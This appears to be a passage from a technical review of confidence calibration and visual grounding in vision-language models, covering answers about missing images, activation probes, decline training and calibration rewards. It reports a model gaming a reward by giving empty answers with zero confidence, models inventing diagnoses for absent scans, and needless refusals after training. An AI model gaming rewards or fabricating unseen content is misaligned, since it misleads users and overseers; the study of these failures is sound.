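When two-thirds of the video frames were removed, the model's stated confidence fell by almost as much as its accuracy. Neighboring frames are often nearly identical, and the error rate on answered questions rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. Ortiz concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know" because its confidence changed by a few percent at most, but this compares the change in confidence with the share of frames lost rather than with the change in accuracy. A confidence threshold of 0.71 also kept the error rate among accepted answers almost unchanged (9.4% before and 9.3% after), while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

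Some of the detailed results support Ortiz's worry. On descriptive questions, such as where something is, coverage stayed at 81% with fewer frames while accuracy among accepted answers fell from 92.6% to 86.4%, though that is only five more errors. In another test, the model saw six frames, all from the first half of each clip. In the letter-only run, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points compared with the full set of frames, and token-probability confidence fell by 1.

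### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In the extreme case, the image never reaches the model, for example because an upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to license plates, and sent them to models with no image attached. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models were the leading ones of late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

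GPT-5 judged the replies and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. On average, the models produced mirages on more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached mirage rates of 90% to 100%. With no image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

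In medical mirages, the model tended to report disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attack were among the most common answers. The prompt for this test falsely included the line "number of image attachments: 1". Mirages were less frequent in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, but adding the same line brought them back at similar rates.

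None of these questions asked for a confidence number, so the rates measure how often models answered without expressing doubt, not how confident they said they were. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing abstention by giving seven open models an explicit "unknown" option. With the image removed, six of them never chose it, and InternVL3 8B chose it 11% of the time. Two of the six, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 32B, were able to use the option, since they chose it for about 80% of images covered in heavy noise.

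Token probabilities may do better here. Lan and colleagues found that, without the image, the models had little overall preference for "yes" or "no" when asked whether an object was present. A threshold on token probability might therefore catch some cases in which a model doesn't choose "unknown".

### High scores without the image

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks. Four models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The percentages without images in this table are calculated from the paper's counts for three multiple-choice benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM covers medical cases.

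| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Every score without images is well above chance, so the question text contains useful clues. But on these three benchmarks Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy, so the 70% to 80% average overstates the effect for that model. The average also includes lucky guesses, since one of the six benchmarks has yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would match at least half of any model's accuracy. The prompts for the three benchmarks in the table required the models to select an answer, so these scores are not evidence that the models would still answer if they were allowed to abstain.

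The text of a question can contain strong clues to the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

GPT-5.1 also did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have a separate, more cautious mode for guessing. The new wording may instead have simply changed how the model approached the question.

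### How calibration rewards a correct mirage

A mirage is harder to recognize as a failure when its answer happens to be right, because the usual measures count it as a success.

Suppose a hospital system asks a model "Is there a fracture?" for 100 patients, but none of the X-rays upload. Ninety of the patients have no fracture. A model that replies "no" every time with 90% confidence gets 90 answers right and misses all ten fractures. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09, which would be excellent for a model that had seen the X-rays.

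The AUROC is only 0.5, as it is for any constant confidence, and that would reveal the problem. But AUROC can't be relied on to reveal it if the text contains clues. A model could be more confident about a routine check-up than about a patient who fell off a ladder, and could rank its right answers above its wrong ones without any X-ray.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all compare confidence with whether the answer matches the answer key, so they don't measure visual grounding. To measure that, a researcher has to change or remove the image and see whether the answer and the confidence change too. A confidence score can do well on all three metrics when a benchmark's answers are predictable without the image, and still stay high when the images are missing.

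Accuracy can also hide smaller losses of grounding. Lan and colleagues edited photographs to replace an object with something unrelated, then asked six open models whether the original object was there. The right answer was always "no", but the models said "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

### Looking for mirages in internal activations

A model may also ignore an image that is present, and its answer may show no sign of this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a question) of two open models, Ovis2.5 2B and Qwen3-VL 32B.

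They first collected examples of each behavior by asking the model each question with and without the image. They labeled the answer given with the image as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as grounded if the model said it could not answer without it. They also paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where the paraphrases led to different labels. This produced pairs with the same image and almost the same question, so a detector could not succeed just by recognizing the topic.

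The detector, called a probe, is a linear classifier trained on the activations. On these pairs, probes on the main stream of activations were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the response did worse in every comparison, but the gap was sometimes small. On medical questions for Ovis, it was right 67% of the time and the probe 68%.

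Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 71% to 97%. These results are less impressive than they look because the labels came from comparing the two responses, which gives an advantage to a probe that compares the two sets of activations. The probe also needs a second run without the image, and a system that has done both runs could simply compare the two answers.

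Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only a proxy. A model can use an X-ray and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. They also propose two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it forms an internal representation of a false image. They present this as a hypothesis, supported indirectly by the finding that probes worked best on the benchmark whose questions give the fewest clues in the text.

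### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tried to remove the behavior instead of detecting it. They argue that ordinary training barely discourages it. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

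Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and $I$ is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question alone almost determines the answer, the difference is close to zero. In the fracture example, where 90% of the answers are "no", a model that ignores every X-ray loses at most 0.47 bits per question. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model is never trained to respond correctly to them.

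The researchers first trained the link between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with their images. They then paired each of 3,000 training questions with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from a different domain. For the last three, they trained the model to respond with a sentence declining to answer.

They applied this recipe to ten open models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in all. On 1,000 new questions, the models answered as if the image were valid for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% after it. A comparison with human labels suggests that the automatic judge overestimates these rates, but the judge and the human labelers ranked the versions that people checked in the same order.

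The averages for Qwen2.5-VL 7B over four training runs show which images remained difficult and what the training cost.

| Image shown | Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The models still had trouble rejecting a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray (swapped scans are also covered in the section on medical images). The rate of needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across training runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. One run of InternVL3 8B cut mirages to 2.9% but refused 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Ahmed and colleagues could shift this balance after training by making the first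 word of a refusal less probable. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, this cut needless refusals from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

The examples of bad images accounted for most of the improvement. Further training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 45% to 96%, which fits the argument about ordinary training. Adding blank images corrected the problem only for blank images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77%. The earlier matching stage seems to have added little for this model, since training on the four kinds of image worked about as well without it.

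A simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged and have a separate program reject images that don't match the question. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the best such filter allowed about as few mirages as training did and caused a similar number of needless refusals, but the trained model gave more right answers on valid images (45% against 38%). On most of the other models, training led to fewer mirages than the filter at the same refusal rate. A detector built from the code released by Ben-Levi and colleagues allowed more mirages than training and gave lower accuracy.

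Ahmed and colleagues tested blank and wrong images but not questions sent without an image, so their results don't show whether the training would stop the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found. They also tested blurred versions of valid images, which were not among the training examples. As the blur increased, the share of questions that a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B declined rose from 29% to 63%. The stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B hardly changed on damaged photographs, so the increase in refusals is at least a step in the right direction, though the model may have declined some questions it would have answered correctly.

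## Training a model to rate its seeing and its reasoning separately

Training can teach a model to decline bad images, and it can also target the model's confidence scores directly. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained VLMs to state two confidences with each answer, one for reading the image and one for reasoning about it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

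The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This improves accuracy, but a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a text-only model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE of 0.37 implies that it stated nearly 100% confidence for every answer. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that better reasoning in VLMs does not automatically bring better calibration.

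### Comparing answers within a group

Xiao and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, eight in this case, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

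The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the answer. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two other terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to its starting point. PPO, an older algorithm, needs an additional network to predict the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO saves memory by using the group instead.

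If all eight of the model's answers to a question are wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question. A reward that includes confidence can still give the less confident answers a higher score.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, from the usual reward. With $q$ as the stated confidence and $Y$ as the outcome (1 or 0), the reward is

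$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

The table shows what a group of four answers to one question would earn.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.57 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.34 | −1 |

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. As derived in the first section, the expected Brier penalty is smallest at $q = p$, so the best policy is to report the true probability. The penalty is then $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, and the expected reward becomes

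$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The average reward rises with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so a model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The squared gap alone would not have this effect. When the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, so an answer that is certain to be wrong ($p = 0$) earns the same reward of 0 as one that is certain to be right ($p = 1$). When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared gap alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0.

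Xiao and colleagues changed the balance between the two terms, giving the squared gap a weight of 2 and correctness a weight of 1. Leaving aside a smaller third term, the expected reward for an honest report is then $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The reward is therefore no longer guaranteed to favor accuracy on hard questions. Accuracy still rose on every benchmark, so the trained models do not seem to have exploited this much.

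Even with equal weights, $p^2$ describes only which behavior pays best, not how easily training gets there. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a paper on text-only models, argues that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and recommends separating the two objectives. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment the conflict cost little, since accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward. (The section on clicking on screens covers a model trained with a similar reward.)

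### Two confidences and their combination

A single confidence score does not show whether a model misread a chart or made a mistake in the arithmetic afterwards. Xiao and colleagues prompt the model to describe what it sees, reason about it, give an answer and then rate its seeing and its reasoning separately from 0 to 10. For example, a trained model chose the right statement about a bar chart of boys and girls in three school grades, but rated its seeing 5 and its reasoning 4.

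The harmonic mean combines the two scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, into one confidence for the answer:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_\text{vis}\,c_\text{reas}}{c_\text{vis} + c_\text{reas}}$$

The harmonic mean of 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so strong reasoning cannot fully make up for a doubtful reading of the image. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the harmonic mean gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary average and 0.121 for the lower of the two scores.

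The two scores are hard to interpret as literal probabilities, though. If a right answer required both a correct reading and correct reasoning, its probability could not exceed the lower score, 0.3 in this example. The harmonic mean is higher than the lower score unless the two scores are equal or one of them is 0.

### A substitute label for perception

An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not whether the model read the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues therefore built a substitute label for the image reading from two measurements on the model's description of the image.

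For the first measurement, they hide a random 80% of the image's patches and recompute the model's token probabilities for the same description. The average change, $D$, is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the probabilities hardly change, the description probably owes little to the image. The second measurement is the average entropy $H$ of the token probabilities, which is high when the model is torn between several possible words. The raw score is

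$$S = \log(D + \epsilon) - \log(H + \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of 0. A description scores well if it depends strongly on the image and the model was sure of its wording. The researchers standardize $S$ within each training batch and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. The third term of the reward, with a weight of 0.4, is minus the squared gap between this label and the stated visual confidence.

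A description that is average for its batch always gets a label of 0.5, whether the model reads most images in the batch correctly or almost none. A model trained on these labels can therefore learn which of its descriptions are more doubtful, but not how often they are right.

The label is also only moderately accurate. Xiao and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions by the untrained model, and the raw score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the alternatives they tried, including agreement among samples. A model can look closely at a blurred digit and still misread it with high confidence, and neither measurement would catch the error.

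The main attraction of the extra pass with the masked image is that it saves money. It makes training about 11% slower, while using Gemini to judge every description would have cost $43,200 per training run.

The last part of the method changes the penalties for individual tokens. When an answer has a negative advantage, tokens in the image description get a heavier penalty if their own visual score is low and a lighter one if it is high. The adjustment multiplies the penalty by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1.

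### Results and what produced them

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them mathematics problems with figures. One benchmark is a subset of another, and one consists of unused questions from the same collection as the training data. The table shows averages for the 4-billion-parameter model as the researchers added the parts of the method one by one. Xiao and colleagues wrote their own VLM implementations of all the rival methods, of which RLCR was the strongest.

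| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no label for perception | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Label from entropy only | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Label from masking only | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Label from both | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Label from both, adjusted token penalties | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

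Most of the gain in accuracy came from RLCR, which alone raised it by 18.8 percentage points. The full method, which rates seeing and reasoning separately, added another 2.3. The right-or-wrong reward did as well as RLCR in Damani and colleagues' text-only experiment, so ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have produced most of those 18.8 points.

Higher accuracy also accounts for much of the improvement in ECE. Between the untrained model and RLCR, accuracy rose by 0.188 and ECE fell by 0.254, so the accuracy gain would explain most of the drop even if confidence had not changed. On DynaMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems with computer-generated figures, average confidence rose slightly, from 0.926 before training to 0.937 after RLCR. RLCR did improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, as the rise in AUROC shows.

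The step from RLCR to the full method looks more like a real gain in calibration. ECE fell by 0.069 while accuracy rose by only 0.023, so most of the improvement must come from better confidence scores. AUROC also rose by 0.069. Asking for two confidences did not improve the results until the visual confidence had its own label.

Damani and colleagues provide clearer evidence of what a calibration reward can add, because they compared it directly with the right-or-wrong reward, though only in text-only models. On HotpotQA, the calibration reward (RLCR) gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for the right-or-wrong reward. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward, so some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar material.

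The smaller differences in Xiao and colleagues' table are uncertain. They ran the finished model five times with different random seeds and found statistically significant improvements over RLCR. But those runs only measure how much one trained model's answers vary. Training the model again might reverse a difference of 0.01 or 0.02.

Some of the ECEs before training are also doubtful. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the untrained model has a published accuracy of 0.514 and an ECE of 0.773. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence would have to be 1.29, which is impossible. One other benchmark has the same problem. Replacing the two ECEs with the highest values an overconfident model could have would lower the average from 0.421 to about 0.38, so the improvement from training would still be large. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the paper gives an ECE before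 training of 0.401 in its main table and 0.204 in its text.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.171 and 0.670 for the best alternative. The method also did better than RLCR on InternVL3.5 4B, a model from another family, with an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.209 and 0.649 for RLCR.

### Does the visual confidence detect misreadings?

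Xiao and colleagues checked the responses to 1,000 problems by hand and marked whether the model had read the image correctly. They report that average visual confidence was 0.91 for correct readings and 0.74 for incorrect ones before training, and 0.79 and 0.36 after. The gap grew from 0.17 to 0.43, which is good evidence that the visual score carries information about perception, despite its imperfect label.

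They also removed the images from DynaMath while keeping the questions.

| | Average confidence with image | Average confidence without image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| Full method | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This result is encouraging for the problem of mirages, because the training questions all came with their images and the masked copies were used only to compute labels. A threshold of 0.5 would probably catch many of the missing images, although it is impossible to tell how many from averages. Xiao and colleagues did not report how confidence changes on dark or blurred photographs. The stated confidence of an untrained small model barely moved on such photographs.

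The evidence for the reasoning confidence is weaker. Xiao and colleagues note that among answers with a visual confidence of 0.8 to 0.9, the reasoning confidence ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, and they conclude that the two scores measure different things. But a wide range only shows that the scores differ. The reasoning score has no label of its own, so it learns only through its effect on the combined confidence. It could therefore absorb any doubt that the visual score leaves out, including doubt about facts the model doesn't know. A better test would be to mark errors in the reasoning and see whether the score falls. (The next section asks whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning at all.)

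*PDCR* (Yoo, 2026) also separates perception from reasoning during training, but to improve accuracy rather than to give the user a confidence score. It sorts a model's steps into the two groups by how much they depend on the image. It then rewards each step according to how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with other steps in the same group.

### Where calibration stayed poor

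On MMMU-Pro, the trained 4-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 0.335, barely better than the best rival's 0.340. It got 45.8% of the questions right, and its average confidence was probably about 0.79.

On unused questions from the training collection, the same model got 81.6% right with an ECE of only 0.026, so its average confidence was between 0.79 and 0.84. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 36 percentage points lower, but confidence was at most slightly lower. The three benchmarks with the lowest accuracy after training also had the three highest ECEs. The model seems to have learned how confident to be on questions like those it was trained on, but not to lower its confidence enough on harder ones.

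MMMU-Pro may be a special problem because it requires specialist knowledge. A model can read a diagram correctly and reason well from it but lack a necessary fact, and the model is not prompted to rate its knowledge separately. The larger model did better on MMMU-Pro, with an ECE of 0.220, but this was still its worst result.

On MMMU-Pro, confidence scores were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than at matching actual accuracy. The smaller model's AUROC rose from 0.610 before training to 0.735 after, so its confidence could still help to select answers for checking.

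Xiao and colleagues manually reviewed 1,000 responses and found that most confident mistakes (wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.40) still involved visual details that the model had invented or misperceived.

### Training with noise on a single object

An earlier method gets its confidence labels by damaging the training images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, used two existing programs to find the object a question refers to and trace its outline. They added noise to that object only. The amount of noise determined the confidence the model should state, from 100% for an undamaged object to 0% for the heaviest noise.

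They first trained the model to reproduce these numbers. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer the target confidence to its opposite, such as 80% to 20%. (At a target of 50% the two are the same, so those examples teach nothing.)

The results varied widely between models. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph, InternVL2 8B's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.129 on the hardest set of questions, while Qwen2-VL 7B still had an ECE of about 0.4 on all three sets. One likely reason is that the training bases confidence on the amount of noise, which may not match the probability of a right answer. A model may recognize a steak easily under moderate noise, but the training would push it to state 50% confidence.

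Calibration did not improve when Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the whole image instead of the object. But Xiao and colleagues got nearly as good results from blurring the whole image as from masking patches (an ECE of 0.105 against 0.098). The two findings are compatible because Xiao and colleagues used the damaged image only to measure how much a description depended on the picture, and never asked the model to state a confidence for it.

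## Does the stated number depend on the reasoning before it?

After describing an image and reasoning about it, a model could state 90% confidence based only on the type of question, ignoring everything it has just written. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that VLMs mostly do ignore it, and that training for calibration can make this worse. They compared Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to VL-Calibration, the version that Xiao and colleagues trained to rate its perception and its reasoning separately.

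Both models state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues mostly worked with the probabilities that the model gave to the eleven possible scores, because these show smaller changes than the written number does. Their average is the expected confidence:

$$\mu(C) = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\,P(C=c)$$

If a model is equally likely to write 7 or 9, its expected confidence is 0.8.

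### Swapping the description, the reasoning or the answer

The first experiment extends one on text-only models. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, kept a question fixed, gave the model different answers to it, and found that the distribution of stated confidence often hardly changed. Yang and colleagues swapped three things separately: the model's description of the image, its reasoning and its answer. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

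$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Like Seo and colleagues, they treated anything up to 0.1 as practically no change. The table gives the share of comparisons below that limit for the 4-billion-parameter models on four mathematics benchmarks.

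| Part swapped | Base model | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The swapped texts were not meant to contain errors, so these figures are weaker evidence against VL-Calibration than they appear. Another model wrote the texts, with instructions to describe the image differently while staying consistent with it, or to reach the same answer by a different method. Rewording a correct description is no reason to change confidence, so stable confidence may well be desirable on this test. It is odd that the base model's confidence changed in about four-fifths of the reasoning swaps.

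Swapping the answer should matter more, since at most one of a set of different answers can be right. Yang and colleagues compared all pairs among five alternatives. If all five answers differ, at least six of the ten pairs contain two wrong answers, and a perfect judge would give both the same low confidence. The base model's 58–72% is therefore close to what a perfect judge would score.

The expected confidence can also change substantially while the divergence stays under the limit of 0.1. Suppose a model writes 9 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and after a swap the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected confidence drops from 0.83 to 0.62, but the divergence is only 0.09.

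The main evidence that calibration training makes confidence less sensitive comes from the smaller VL-Calibration model. At 8 billion parameters, the difference for descriptions was modest (64–73% for the base model, 70–79% after training). According to the paper's appendix, two other training methods, RLCR and ConfTuner, made confidence somewhat more sensitive to the swaps.

### Hiding the trace

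In the next experiment, Yang and colleagues hid text instead of replacing it. A language model uses earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and they blocked attention to a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trace while leaving the answer visible. Confidence fell modestly as they hid more of the trace, up to 75%, but rose again when they hid all of it. They conclude that VLMs generate confidence "without meaningfully consulting the preceding trajectory", where "trajectory" means the description, reasoning and answer together.

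The dip and the rise have a more ordinary explanation. A trace with three-quarters of its tokens missing is gibberish, which might well lower a model's confidence. When the whole trace is hidden, the input is a clean question, image and answer. This is a familiar format, and models tend to be overconfident in it. The visible answer also came from the trace, so the trace still influences the stated confidence indirectly.

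Work on text-only models suggests what the number might be based on in that case. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B at particular tokens and measured the effect on its stated confidence. At the token just after the answer, before any request for a rating, the model appeared to estimate how well the answer fitted the question, and it appeared to retrieve that estimate later. When they stopped the position that outputs the number from attending to the question and answer, the number changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked its attention to the token after the answer, the number changed in up to 21% of cases.

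Judging how well an answer fits a question doesn't require a reasoning trace, so a VLM that works this way could behave just as Qwen3-VL did under masking while still evaluating its answer. In Magistral Small, a text-only reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues found confidence information spread over the trace as well, so the mechanism may differ when models reason at length.

### Before and after "wait"

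Models often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" or "I made a mistake". Yang and colleagues found at least one such phrase in 22.5% of the traces from the 4-billion-parameter base model and in 57.2% of those from VL-Calibration. They cut the trace just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence containing it, attached the model's original final answer both times, and compared the two confidence values.

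Expected confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and neither model showed a systematic drop. In one example, the base model's reasoning contained six hesitations, and it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. Larger changes were more common for VL-Calibration, which does not fit the idea that calibration training disconnects confidence from the reasoning trace.

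Whether confidence should drop after a hesitation depends on what the hesitation is about. Suppose a model calculates 12, writes "wait, I misread the axis", and ends with 15. The correction makes 15 look more plausible. If a model instead writes that a correct step may be wrong, its confidence should fall. Averaging over both kinds of hesitation could give a change near zero even if the model's stated confidence responds to its reasoning.

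Phrases such as "let me check the figure again" may also be a learned pattern of text rather than a sign that the model looks at the image again. Shi, Yang and colleagues test this in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* by replacing the image with a similar one after the model has reasoned about it and checking whether the model detects the change. If the phrases are only a habit of style, a confidence score should not depend on them.

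### Two Trajectory-Grounding Scores

Yang and colleagues turned their experiments into two scores. TGS-self is the difference that the model's own trace makes to its expected confidence:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr]$$

Here $\tau$ is the trace, $\tau_{\text{masked}}$ is the same trace completely hidden, and the average is over questions. Yang and colleagues interpret a value near zero as blindness to the trace and a negative value as "anti-grounding".

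TGS-pair uses traces written by other models and tests whether an error in them lowers confidence. For an error in the description, it is

$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{vis}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid v^{+}, r, a) - \mu(C \mid v^{-}, r, a)\bigr]$$

where $v^{+}$ is the good description, $v^{-}$ the one with the error, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The scores for reasoning and answer have the same form, and the published figure is the average of the three.

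Yang and colleagues made a good trace by giving the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL an image, a question and the correct answer, and having it write a description and a line of reasoning. For example, if the question asks for the difference between two bars on a chart, the good trace might give their values as 12 and 8, subtract, and answer 4. The bad description gives the values as 12 and 6, but the reasoning and answer stay the same. The bad reasoning contains a slip such as 12 − 8 = 5 but still ends with the answer 4. The bad answer is 5, after a description and reasoning that support 4.

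A smaller model planted the errors in the descriptions and reasoning, typically changing fewer than 2% of the words, and simple rules produced the wrong answers. The full set has 18,295 comparisons for each of the three parts. When InternVL3.5 8B judged 400 pairs of each kind, it picked out the flawed side in 72% to 76% of them, where guessing would give 50%. Some planted errors may therefore be faint or harmless. But the judge missed about 27% of the wrong answers too, and those were wrong by construction, so much of the shortfall is probably the judge's own weakness. (The section on false statements in a model's own reasoning covers whether models correct such errors.)

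### Better calibration, lower grounding scores

The table gives averages over ten benchmarks, six of them in mathematics and geometry.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, base | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

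Calibration and error detection improved greatly, while the grounding scores fell. The fall in TGS-self is well outside the margin of error at both model sizes, although the smaller trained model's score is indistinguishable from zero. The fall in TGS-pair could be due to chance at 4 billion parameters, but it is more believable at 8 billion because it recurred when Yang and colleagues had two smaller models write the good traces.

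TGS-self can mislead because it averages over right and wrong answers. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer when its trace is hidden. When the trace is visible, it still states 0.9 for right answers but 0.5 for wrong ones. If 70% of its answers are right, its TGS-self is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. This model is badly anti-grounded by Yang and colleagues' interpretation, even though it can detect errors only when it sees the trace. Calibration training teaches an overconfident model to lower its confidence, and if the model does so based on the trace, hiding the trace should raise its confidence again. Comparing the AUROC with and without the trace would be more informative.

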